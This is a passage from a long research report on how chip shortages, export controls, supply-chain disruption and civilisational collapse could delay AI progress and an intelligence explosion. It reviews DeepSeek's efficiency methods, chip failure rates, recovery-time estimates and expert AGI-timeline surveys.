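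The large Asian manufacturers reported no such trouble. SK Hynix, a South Korean memory maker, said there was "almost no chance" that the shortage would affect it. TSMC said in April that it had several suppliers and a safety stock, and expected no effect in the near term. The war also threatened the gas that fuels many of Taiwan's power stations. *TSMC no prevé que la guerra en Oriente Medio interrumpa el suministro* (Avcıoğlu, 2026) reports that in April the authorities had secured enough liquefied natural gas to last until at least May and were looking for more.

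By July the United States had become the leading source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). In November, when about 30 per cent of the world's helium supply was still cut off, the chemist Sophia Hayes told Marketplace that she had not heard of any company shutting a plant. TSMC's revenue rose from $40.2 billion in the second quarter to $46.7 billion in the third.

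Taiwan lost most of its usual supply of helium, which it cannot replace with another material, but its main chipmaker kept growing. Helium is a small part of the cost of an advanced chip, so chipmakers could pay far more for it, and they needed only to find another seller. The episode closely resembles the rare-earth shortage of 2010, except that it did not prompt a burst of invention. It does not show what would happen if chipmakers lost an input that only one country can supply.

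### Export controls

In October 2022 the United States barred Nvidia from selling China its best AI chips, the A100 and the H100. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as an H100 but exchanged data with neighbouring chips less than half as fast. The United States banned that too a year later. The next version, the H20, had about 15 per cent of the H100's peak calculating speed but slightly faster memory, so it was poor for training models but good for running them. The US government stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer, but Chinese officials, who want companies to buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers, discouraged purchases. In December President Trump said he would permit sales of the more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue.

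The American government's restrictions on China's chip supply are the closest thing to an experiment on a chip shortage, because the reasons for them had little to do with the quality of Chinese research. But the restrictions were partial and gradual. Companies had time to build up stocks, and the rules changed almost every year.

DeepSeek, a laboratory that grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, drew the most attention. Its V3 model of December 2024 matched leading American models of the preceding months on many tests. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.79 million GPU-hours on H800s, or about $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier with broadly similar abilities, took about eleven times as many GPU-hours on H100s. DeepSeek said that the $5.6 million covers only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments.

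DeepSeek described its methods in detail. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only the parts of its network that suit each token, so 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active at a time. It does much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. It also uses multi-head latent attention, which compresses the data the model stores about earlier text. Epoch calculated that in Kimi K2.6, a later model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the same method roughly quadruples the arithmetic for that part of the work but greatly reduces the data the chip has to fetch from memory. Fetching is the slower step when a model generates text, so the extra arithmetic is worthwhile.

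Other methods addressed the H800's restrictions more directly. DeepSeek's engineers wrote programs that kept processors calculating while data crossed the slow links between chips. They also limited each token to experts on at most four servers, which kept most of the traffic on faster connections. Developers with H100s had less reason to do this, because the links between those chips are faster.

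Alibaba has published a similar case from running models. Its Aegaeon system lets many rarely used models share the same chips, and in a trial of several months it cut the number of Nvidia chips needed for those models from 1,192 to 213. The saving comes from using time when chips would otherwise be idle, so a company can make this saving only once.

### Whether scarcity made the models efficient

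These methods are good evidence that a shortage redirects research, as the Civil War blockade did with research on cotton machinery. It is harder to tell whether Chinese laboratories found more improvements in total than they would have with plenty of chips. Three other explanations account for much of the laboratories' success.

Chinese AI companies had more chips than the US export controls suggest. High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent company, had bought about 10,000 A100s before the controls began. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including H800s and H20s. Smugglers also brought chips into China. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Chinese companies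 can also rent chips abroad, and the *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres.

They could also learn from foreign models through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports strict export controls, and outsiders cannot check its figures. In the peer-reviewed version of its R1 paper, DeepSeek denied deliberately training on the output of OpenAI's models but said that its web data may have contained some. Distillation saves far more compute when somebody else has already built a better model, so it could not make up for a shortage that hit every laboratory.

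Laboratories with plenty of chips also became more efficient over the same period. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in January 2025 that V3 was roughly in line with the existing trend. The cost of reaching a given level of performance had been falling about fourfold a year, he wrote, and V3 came close to the performance of American models 7 to 10 months older. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Amodei has the same conflict of interest, but prices are consistent with his argument. GPT-4o was four to six times cheaper at launch than GPT-4 had been at its launch, according to Epoch.

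Several of the ideas came from richer organisations. Google researchers developed the modern mixture of experts, and a team at Meta had already published a version of the multi-token prediction that V3 uses. Keller Jordan, an American researcher, devised the optimiser Muon, a rule for adjusting a model's parameters, for small models. Moonshot later reported that Muon roughly halved the compute it needed for training. Scarcity did not produce the original ideas, but Chinese engineers made these methods work at large scale, which is difficult and valuable.

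Leaders of Chinese laboratories have mostly described the shortage as a handicap. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. He guessed that Chinese laboratories needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. They needed twice as much because their model designs and training methods were weaker, and twice as much again because they got less out of their data. If he was right, nearly two years of export controls had not yet made Chinese laboratories more efficient than their best foreign rivals.

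At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal of compute to next-generation research. Tang Jie, a founder of the AI lab Zhipu, warned that the gap with the United States might be widening despite the success of Chinese open models. Both men had some reason to exaggerate the problem, because complaints about chips may win subsidies or exemptions, but companies seeking customers and investors also have reasons to play down a handicap.

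Chip scarcity has delayed DeepSeek at least once. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that the company had tried to train its next large model on Huawei chips, with Huawei engineers on site, but had failed to complete a successful run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and postponed the release. In its technical report for V3.2, published that December, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to its having been trained with less compute than leading closed models.

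### The size of the lag

*The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone may download and most of which are now Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by about four months. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Kimi K2.6 scored 152 in the spring of 2026, 8 points below GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April. That is about seven months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of about 14 points a year. The AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the lag on cyber tasks was four to seven months. Epoch's comparison of all Chinese models with the American frontier since 2023 gives an average lag of seven months.

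These figures include the effects of money, talent and data as well as chips, which makes the delay caused by a chip shortage look longer than it is. They also come from laboratories that had a leader to follow. A follower can copy published methods, train on the leader's output and avoid approaches that have already failed, which makes the delay look shorter. This second bias is probably the more important one. If every laboratory in the world had been as short of chips as DeepSeek, nobody would have built the models that DeepSeek was four to seven months behind.

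A shortage in China might bring an intelligence explosion closer everywhere. DeepSeek published its methods, so laboratories with many more chips could adopt them. If shortages lead to techniques that better-supplied laboratories can use, progress could be faster than if chips had been plentiful everywhere. Moonshot's use of DeepSeek's attention method shows that such techniques spread, at least within China. American companies keep the designs of their best models secret, so it is difficult to judge how much they have gained.

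### How fast algorithms improve

Estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress vary too widely to show whether it sped up after 2022, as it might have if shortages had spurred efficiency. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown (2020) of OpenAI found that the compute needed to match an early image-recognition system fell 44-fold in seven years. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months.

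| Estimate | What it covers | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training image classifiers, 2012–19 | 1.7-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Training language models, 2012–23 | 2.8-fold (1.8 to 5.3) |
| Amodei | Cost of a given level of performance | about 4-fold |
| Highest estimate listed by Cunningham and colleagues | The whole process of building a model | 10-fold |

The estimates in the table measure different things. The later and higher ones tend to include gains from better data and from methods that improve a model after its main training, so the table does not show that progress has sped up. According to Epoch, the price of using a model of a given quality has fallen even faster, by 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the task. Some of that drop came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins.

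A study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) suggests that a shortage might reduce the benefit of good algorithms. They retrained small models with and without the main innovations of 2012 to 2023 and used estimates from other studies for those they had not tested. Together, these explained less than a 100-fold gain, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho's estimates imply. Most of the missing gain appeared only at larger scale, mainly from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The more compute a laboratory used, the more the transformer saved. A laboratory restricted to small runs would have benefited much less from the transformer and might have underrated it.

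### Whether the frontier has slowed

Shortages have not yet visibly slowed progress in the best models. Epoch scored GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year, compared with 14 points a year on its trend line since September 2024. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4 came out in 2023, and the IEA expected spending by five large technology companies to grow by another 75 per cent in 2026, from more than $400 billion in 2025.

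A modest slowdown would be hard to see in these scores. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that the index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency. If extra compute raises the index as much as efficiency does, and algorithmic efficiency triples each year, then the index would rise about 16 points a year with training compute growing fourfold a year, and 13 with compute growing 2.5-fold. That difference is too small to detect reliably from a few models a year, each with some error in its score. AI systems that speed up research could also hide the effect of scarcer chips, since METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

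A steady trend also does not show how fast progress would have been without the shortages. If TSMC had been able to fill every order, laboratories would have had more chips in 2025 and 2026 and would presumably have used some of them for experiments. The shortage may have delayed their progress by several months.

The effects also take time to appear. A chip ordered today must be made and installed in a data centre before it can train a model, and that model may appear a year or more after the chip was sold. The models of 2026 were trained partly on chips from the rapid expansion of 2023 and 2024. If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year and the leading laboratories cannot keep increasing their share, the models of 2027 and 2028 would be the first to show a clear effect.

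## Scenario studies of collapse and recovery

The world's stock of AI chips kept growing through the shortages of 2024 to 2026. Nobody has seen it shrink, so estimates of what a severe loss would do come from scenarios. The scenarios combine measurements, such as where the factories are and how often chips fail, with guesses about how people would respond. Estimates for more severe damage depend more on these guesses.

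### A supply chain with few alternatives

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the fast memory that sits beside AI processors. The Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated in 2024 that Taiwan had 69 per cent of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips in 2022, and South Korea the other 31 per cent. They expected Taiwan's share to fall to 47 per cent in 2032. TSMC began making Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona in 2025, but the chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

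The finished chips are concentrated too. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in their sample of 500 large systems, and China 15 per cent.

Chip factories need constant maintenance. An EUV lithography machine has about 100,000 parts from suppliers in several countries, and ASML keeps engineers at its customers' plants to service the machines. A factory cut off from these suppliers might run for months on its spare parts, but probably not for years.

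Installed chips last longer. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Faulty processors caused 148 of them, and faulty processor memory caused 72. If each of those 220 faults had ruined a chip, about 9 per cent of the chips would have failed in a year, and at that rate half would have been left after seven years. This probably overstates permanent losses, because some chips work again after a restart or repair. But the chips were also fairly new, and older ones may fail more often. Titan, an earlier American supercomputer, ran for nearly seven years with 18,688 graphics processors, though its operators had to rework or replace many of them. George Ostrouchov and colleagues (2020) found that the processors' reliability depended strongly on how well they were cooled.

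Cloud companies usually spread the cost of their servers over five or six years, mainly because newer chips make the old ones uneconomic. Without newer chips, the owners would have good reason to keep the old ones running. A loss of 9 per cent a year is also far below the rate of decline that would prevent an explosion in the earlier example from Ord's equation.

Electricity is a more immediate weakness. Backup generators at data centres typically have fuel for a few days at most. Large transformers can take two years or more to replace even when the factories that make them are working normally.

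### The loss of Taiwan's chip factories

In one scenario, Taiwan's chip factories stop but the rest of the world stays intact. In a 2021 report, the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated that a one-year stoppage would cost makers of electronic devices about $490 billion in revenue, and that replacing the factories elsewhere would take at least three years and $350 billion. Three years looks optimistic, since TSMC's chief executive says a new manufacturing process takes five to seven years to reach full production, and most of the people who know how to run these factories live in Taiwan. Money would be less of an obstacle, because five technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital investment in 2025.

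Damage to the wider economy could make that money harder to raise. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about 10 per cent of its output, or $10 trillion, and that a blockade would cost about 5 per cent in the first year. These figures come from models of trade and finance, and there has been no comparable event to check them against.

AI researchers would keep almost everything they had, including installed chips, trained models, published papers and most of their colleagues. If the stock of AI chips had been growing 3.3-fold a year, about 70 per cent of it would be less than a year old. Factories elsewhere could then replace most of the chips that failed by producing even a tenth of the industry's previous output.

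The earlier example from Ord's equation, which uses invented starting values, gives a rough idea of the delay. In that example, the explosion is 2.3 years away if compute grows 3.3-fold a year, and 5.7 years away if all chip deliveries stop and 9 per cent of the chips fail each year. Lost growth accounts for most of the extra 3.4 years, and chip failures for about eight months. The example assumes that progress can accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. If it cannot, the delay would last at least until new factories opened.

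Governments might respond by speeding up AI research for military reasons. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about a quarter of the world's AI compute in 2025. If the United States has three-quarters of the world's AI compute, its government could roughly triple these laboratories' share by taking over chips that serve other customers. In the same example, this would bring the explosion forward from 5.7 years away to 3.1, still later than the original 2.3. To beat the original date, the laboratories would need more than five times their previous research compute. They might get it if they also stopped serving their own customers and the government replaced the lost revenue.

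A military programme might advance AI research less than its budget would suggest. American spending in the Second World War sped up radar and electronic computing, but an army short of chips might use them for drones, intelligence work and cyber operations rather than for experiments on better algorithms. Secrecy would also stop laboratories from learning from one another. Models of chip supply cannot predict whether a government would concentrate its chips on research, because that depends on political judgement.

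### A war or pandemic that destroys several leading economies

Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) used models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how many people would starve after a nuclear war. In their worst case, a war between the United States and Russia, smoke from burning cities blocks so much sunlight that global calorie production falls by about 90 per cent within three or four years. More than 5 billion people could die, compared with more than 2 billion after a war between India and Pakistan. The cooling would fade over roughly a decade.

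The link between cold weather and poor harvests is well tested, but researchers dispute how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. Jon Reisner and colleagues (2018) at Los Alamos simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot would rise high enough to cause a nuclear winter. The famine estimates also depend on how people would respond, including whether countries with food would share it and how quickly farmers would switch crops.

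In a severe pandemic, the main uncertainty is whether survivors could keep essential services running. Rodriguez, who studied several levels of damage for the Forethought Foundation, starts with a case in which half the world's people die but buildings and the climate are undamaged. One expert told her that some specialists expect the economy to collapse if 40 per cent of people die or stop working, but she could not find a written source for this. Most of the experts she interviewed thought it very unlikely that food, water, power and government would all fail everywhere. She agrees, mainly because four billion people would remain and some regions would suffer less. These judgements are informed opinion, since no modern economy has lost half its people.

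A collapse could set AI back more than the economy as a whole because AI hardware is in so few countries. If both the United States and China lost their power grids, about 90 per cent of the computing power in Pilz's sample would be idle. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson (2022) rank Australia, New Zealand and Iceland among the islands most likely to keep feeding themselves after a nuclear winter. All three have data centres, but none makes advanced chips or the machines that produce them.

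The software would survive more easily. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, and at one byte each they fit on one hard drive. Anyone can download the model, so copies exist in many countries. A surviving university might have a good model, the papers that explain how to build it, and a few people who understand them, but far too few chips to improve on it.

If the survivors had 1 per cent of the previous research compute and λ were 0.5, as in the earlier example, they would do research at a tenth of the old pace. If 9 per cent of their chips also failed each year, their research would never add up to more than about two years' worth at the old pace. The explosion requires five, so it would have to wait until somebody could make chips again.

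China's attempt to build its own extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines suggests how long it might take to rebuild the supply chain for advanced chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, which included former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. China has 1.4 billion people, a large electronics industry and access to second-hand parts. A smaller group of surviving countries would probably need several decades to rebuild the whole supply chain, judging from this one unfinished project, although they could make simpler chips much sooner.

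Military rivalry among the survivors could shorten the delay to an intelligence explosion. A government that feared its neighbours might pay for a chip industry that was too risky for any private investor. But food, fuel and conventional weapons would come first, and older chips would be good enough for most weapons. In this scenario, a military programme is more likely to speed up the recovery than to make the explosion happen earlier than it would have without the collapse.

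### A global loss of industry

Rodriguez defines civilisational collapse as the near-total failure of the world's critical systems, including industrial farming, power, transport and government, for more than six months. She mainly examines whether a collapse would lead to human extinction within about a generation. She does not estimate the probability of the catastrophes that might cause one.

She thinks extinction would be very unlikely after a catastrophe that killed 90 per cent of people, damaged infrastructure and severely cooled the climate. Even if 99.99 per cent died, leaving 800,000 people, she considers extinction fairly unlikely. Her best guess is that the chance of extinction passes 50 per cent when between 80,000 and 8,000 people remain.

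Stored food, fuel and goods would give the survivors a "grace period" of about one to ten years to learn to feed themselves. Between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers today, and many already have the necessary skills. But several European expeditions starved in places where local people lived well, because the explorers did not know how to find or prepare the local food. City dwellers might have the same problem.

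Rodriguez also calculates the chance that every group of survivors dies out. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99 to the power of 800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 and the same odds, it rises to 45 per cent. But their fates may not be independent, because a long nuclear winter or a disease that travels between groups could hurt many of them at once.

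If Rodriguez is right, even an extreme collapse would probably leave people who could eventually rebuild, but AI research would stop. Chips would be useless without power, and few would still work after decades in damp, abandoned buildings. Digital copies of AI models would not last much longer, since hard drives fail and memory chips slowly lose their data. In 2020 the software company GitHub stored a copy of its public code in an Arctic mine, on film designed to last a thousand years, but the archive predates today's leading models.

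### Whether industry is a "one-shot affair"

The astronomer Fred Hoyle argued in *Of Men and Galaxies* (1964) that industrial civilisation could arise only once on each planet, calling it "a one-shot affair". Once the coal, oil and richest metal ores are gone, he wrote, no species, however capable, could climb from primitive conditions to advanced technology. Today in Science History's *One-Shot Quotes* reproduces the passage.

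Hoyle was answering the idea that another intelligent species might replace humanity. Such a species might appear millions of years later, when cities and machines had rusted or been buried. Human survivors would be much better off because they would have the metal already mined. The world has roughly four tonnes of steel in use per person today, so 80 million survivors would inherit about 400 tonnes each. The steel would rust, and melting it takes a great deal of heat, but survivors wouldn't need to find rich iron ore for a long time.

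Fuel depletion is a better reason to take Hoyle seriously. In the *Aeon* essay *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?* (2015), Lewis Dartnell, an astrobiologist who writes about how people might rebuild after a catastrophe, asks whether anyone would have tried the wasteful early steam engines without cheap coal. The history of Newcomen's engine suggests not. Without such engines to learn from, engineers would have found it much harder to develop efficient steam turbines or internal combustion engines.

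Survivors could generate electricity from wind and water, but they would find it harder to produce enough heat to smelt metal, make glass and roast the ingredients of concrete. Dartnell thinks most of this heat would have to come from burning something, and that wood could replace coal. According to Long Now's *how hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch*, his answer to the question in the title is "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult". Using wood for heat and renewable energy for electricity, as he proposes, would work only for a fairly small population.

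BBC Science Focus' *What if the ancient Carboniferous forests hadn't created the oil and gas* notes that wood holds only half as much energy as coal, and that Britain had fewer than 10 million people when wood began to run short there. But the energy wood could supply per person depends heavily on population. As a rough estimate, if each of the world's 4 billion or so hectares of forest yielded one tonne of dry wood a year, 80 million people could have about 250 megawatt-hours each, nearly three times the average American's total energy use today, while 8 billion people would get only 2.5 megawatt-hours each. In practice, much of the forest is too remote to use, and making charcoal wastes at least half the energy in the wood. Still, wood could support some heavy industry, as charcoal does in Brazilian ironworks today.

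In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), Will MacAskill is more optimistic than Dartnell. The video channel A Happier World, in a script summarising the book's chapter on collapse, considers what would happen if 99 per cent of people died. The 80 million survivors would be about as many people as were alive in 2500 BCE, but they would have tools, buildings, libraries and some engineers and chemists. They could take old machines apart to learn how to build new ones. The channel concludes that they would probably industrialise again, though it could take centuries.

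The script gives the rebuilding of Hiroshima as an encouraging example. The atomic bomb destroyed or damaged 90 per cent of the city's buildings, and the population recovered within about a decade. But the rest of Japan could send food, materials and workers. Survivors of a global collapse would have no such help, so Hiroshima is better evidence for recovery after damage to a few cities or countries than after a global collapse.

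MacAskill thinks survivors of a collapse would probably need coal at first, and that industrialising without it would be very hard. In a review of his book *What We Owe the Future*, Clover (2022) reports that MacAskill defends the move away from fossil fuels partly because it would leave accessible coal for these survivors. Clover expects many readers to find that reason too abstract, or even absurd.

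Plenty of coal remains for now. BP's 2021 review of world energy put proven reserves at more than a trillion tonnes, enough for 139 years at the 2020 rate of production. The largest American coal mine, North Antelope Rochelle in Wyoming, is a surface mine that has in recent years produced about 60 million tonnes a year, roughly what all of Britain mined in 1850. Survivors without its giant machines could dig only a fraction of that, and the mine is far from any river large enough to carry coal. How much of the world's remaining coal people could reach with simple tools is a matter of judgement rather than data.

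Hoyle was therefore probably wrong about a collapse in this century. He may be right about one that comes after people have burned the accessible coal, or about a series of collapses that each use up more of what is left.

### How long recovery might take

Existential Crunch's *How long until recovery after collapse?*, a 2024 literature review by Florian Jehn, estimates that going from hunting and gathering to a modern industrial society would take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. Jehn adds up three stages. Farming takes about 2,000 years to become established, judging by archaeological evidence from the Near East. Getting from there to a complex pre-industrial state takes about 2,500 years, according to a study of 23 regions. Industrialisation takes about 500 years, based on the falling share of workers in farming since 1500.

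The first two figures rest on data from many societies, although no society went through all the stages at the typical speed. The third has much weaker support, because industry arose independently only once. The total also holds only if conditions stay favourable throughout. Jehn expects survivors to return to a pre-industrial level in a few thousand years if the environment allows, but he is much less sure that they would industrialise.

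Rodriguez's estimate is more optimistic, though she published it in a rough draft and warned that parts of the draft were probably wrong. She starts from a guess that a farming society takes 10,000 years on average to industrialise, then multiplies this by several factors that could make the second attempt faster or slower than the first.

| Factor | Speed relative to the first time |
|---|---|
| Natural resources and salvaged goods | 0.5 to 1.5 |
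| Knowledge in books and objects | 1.1 to 2 |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 |
| Possible aversion to technology | 0.9 to 1 |
| All factors multiplied | 2.7 to 90 |

Dividing 10,000 years by the combined factor gives a recovery time of about 100 to 3,700 years. If the Industrial Revolution was a lucky accident that would normally take 90,000 years, the same calculation gives 1,000 to 33,000 years.

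Every number in the table is a judgement. The one for institutions is the most important, and Rodriguez describes it as very speculative. Without it, the combined factor is 0.5 to 9, so recovery takes about 1,100 to 18,400 years and the second attempt could be slower than the first. On her figures, books and salvaged goods alone do not guarantee a fast recovery.

She may have given books too little weight. People spent much of the time between early farming and industry finding out what was possible, and survivors would already know that germs cause disease and that moving a magnet in a coil produces electricity. Rodriguez counts about 80,000 libraries in countries that have very dry regions and would probably not be involved in a nuclear war. A single salvaged tool could also save much work. The first precise metal screws took two or three centuries to perfect, but anyone who found a good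 one could use it to cut more.

Some skills are hard to learn from a book or an object. The designer Thomas Thwaites, who could consult all of modern civilisation, tried to make a toaster from raw materials, and Long Now reports that it worked for thirty seconds. People on the Torres Islands in the Pacific lost the ability to build seagoing canoes, though they lived surrounded by sea. Survivors would probably relearn farming and basic medicine quickly, but advanced manufacturing depends much more on practice.

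A second industrialisation would probably be faster than the first if many books survived and people could still reach some coal. Lack of knowledge limited progress for most of history, and the knowledge that survived would more than make up for the missing fuel. If the survivors had only scattered forests for fuel, or lost the ability to read before rebuilding anything, the second industrialisation could easily be slower.

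### Decades, centuries or for ever

The most important difference between the scenarios is whether an industrial region survives somewhere. According to Existential Crunch, China reduced the share of its workers in farming from about 80 to 25 per cent in only 50 years, because it could buy machines and learn from countries that had already industrialised. If one region kept its factories, the others could recover in the same way, and the delay to an intelligence explosion might be a few decades. If every region lost its industry, nobody could sell the survivors machine tools or train their engineers.

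Rebuilding industry would not be enough for an intelligence explosion, which would also need advanced chips. Jehn measures recovery by the share of people who work in farming, but a country can have few farmers and still be unable to make these chips. No country today makes them entirely by itself, so a world of 80 million people would probably have too few specialists. If that population grew by 1 per cent a year, it would take about 250 years to reach a billion. A delay of centuries is therefore likely even if the survivors quickly restore farming, steel and electricity.

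AI progress could be unusually fast once a recovering society had good chips. The first time, researchers spent decades learning how to make neural networks work. If their papers survived, their successors could start with the transformer and the methods for training it, and build capable AI almost as soon as they had enough compute. The collapse would then delay the start of an intelligence explosion by centuries but shorten the last stage before it.

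Natural disasters are unlikely to make such a delay permanent. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall (2019) infer from the long survival of the genus *Homo* that the yearly risk of natural extinction is probably below 1 in 870,000, which adds up to less than 0.6 per cent over 5,000 years. But a small, scattered population could be more vulnerable, and the estimate excludes dangers that people create. Rodriguez has become more worried about permanent stagnation since she wrote her draft, mainly because extreme warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years.

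Haydn Belfield, who studies existential risk, reviews the subject in a chapter of Routledge's *How Worlds Collapse*. In a comment on the script by A Happier World, he writes that a collapse is unlikely to cause extinction or be unrecoverable, but that neither can be ruled out. He thinks the more important question is which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world.

Those systems could also affect whether an intelligence explosion happens at all. People who blamed technology for the collapse might refuse to develop advanced AI. Rodriguez doubts that such a refusal would last, because every group would have to maintain it for centuries while any group could gain an advantage by giving it up. A ban on advanced AI alone would be easier to keep than a ban on all technology, since a society could still have electricity, medicine and ordinary computers. But a single world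 government, or a small number of states that trusted one another, would probably have to enforce the ban.

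## Forecasts and expert surveys

Many published dates for advanced AI leave out the risk of collapse, because the researchers who collected them told people to ignore major disruption.

### What survey respondents had to assume

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013: attendees of conferences on the philosophy of AI, attendees of conferences on general AI, members of a Greek AI association, and 100 of the most cited AI researchers. They asked when there would be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They told respondents to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The 170 people who replied, out of 549, gave median dates of 2022, 2040 and 2075.

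Respondents could answer "never", and 16.5 per cent did so for the 90 per cent date. Because the question ruled out disruption, those answers should reflect doubts about the technology rather than fear of a collapse. An earlier survey of 35 people by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom used a narrower condition, "Assuming no global catastrophe halts progress", and the median date for a 50 per cent chance was 2050.

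The research group AI Impacts (2022) used Müller and Bostrom's sentence word for word in its questionnaire, though its definition of HLMI requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) states the condition beside the result. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which covers the 2023 survey, shortens it to "If science continues undisrupted". Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the newest results, from 1,580 researchers surveyed in December 2024, and gives the date as the year researchers expect HLMI, without the condition. AI Impacts treats the surveys as one series, so the same assumption presumably applies to the 2024 results.

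The table shows the dates by which respondents thought there was a 50 per cent chance of HLMI and of a separate milestone, machines able to take over every occupation.

| Survey | HLMI | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The two milestones are nearly the same, yet the latest dates for them are 56 years apart. Confusion about the question could therefore affect the forecasts more than leaving out collapse.

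The assumption is reasonable if the aim is to learn how hard AI researchers think the technical problem is. It clearly excludes a collapse, and probably also a war that destroyed Taiwan's chip factories. It's less clear whether a long chip shortage counts as a "major negative disruption", so some respondents may have allowed for one while others did not.

### Forecasts without that assumption

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. To qualify as AGI, a commercial AI system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. If that happens, the experts' median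 date is 2050, and the median for superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, is 2047.

The institute's description of the question includes no instruction to ignore disruption, so experts could count a collapse in the remaining 20 per cent, along with slow progress, a ban, or disagreement about whether AGI had arrived. But the 2050 date applies only to futures in which AGI arrives. In those futures, the experts put a 75 per cent chance on AGI arriving in 2065 or earlier, so their overall chance of AGI would reach 50 per cent in about 2057 or 2058.

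On 26 July 2026, Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, listed October 2032 as the date for the first general AI system. Its forecasters don't have to assume that science continues undisturbed, and they can put some probability beyond the last date offered. But a severe collapse would probably shut down the website, so they have little to gain by allowing for one.

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, allows for slower growth in chips, investment and energy. In some simulations AI takes over AI research, but the intelligence explosion then dies down, and reaching superintelligence requires more compute. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, put the median date for AI that can do all of a leading laboratory's coding at mid-2032, with a 10 per cent chance that it arrives by mid-2027 and a 10 per cent chance that it arrives after 2085.

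The references in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) list the group's November 2026 update as "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". By then the group had made clear that its dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. That assumption excludes a deliberate slowdown and, read literally, a war or collapse that holds AI back. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He adds that these dates would be later if laboratories or governments agreed to slow down.

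80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed forecasts from five groups of experts and found that every group had shortened its estimates, but none seemed especially reliable. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts may still be too cautious. They expected that by the end of 2026, the longest software task AI could complete 80 per cent of the time would be one that takes a person 3.4 hours. Claude Mythos Preview had already reached 3.1 hours in May.

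### How long a compute slowdown would delay AI

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* derives its fixed ratio between growth in compute and growth in METR's time horizon from two equations:

Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

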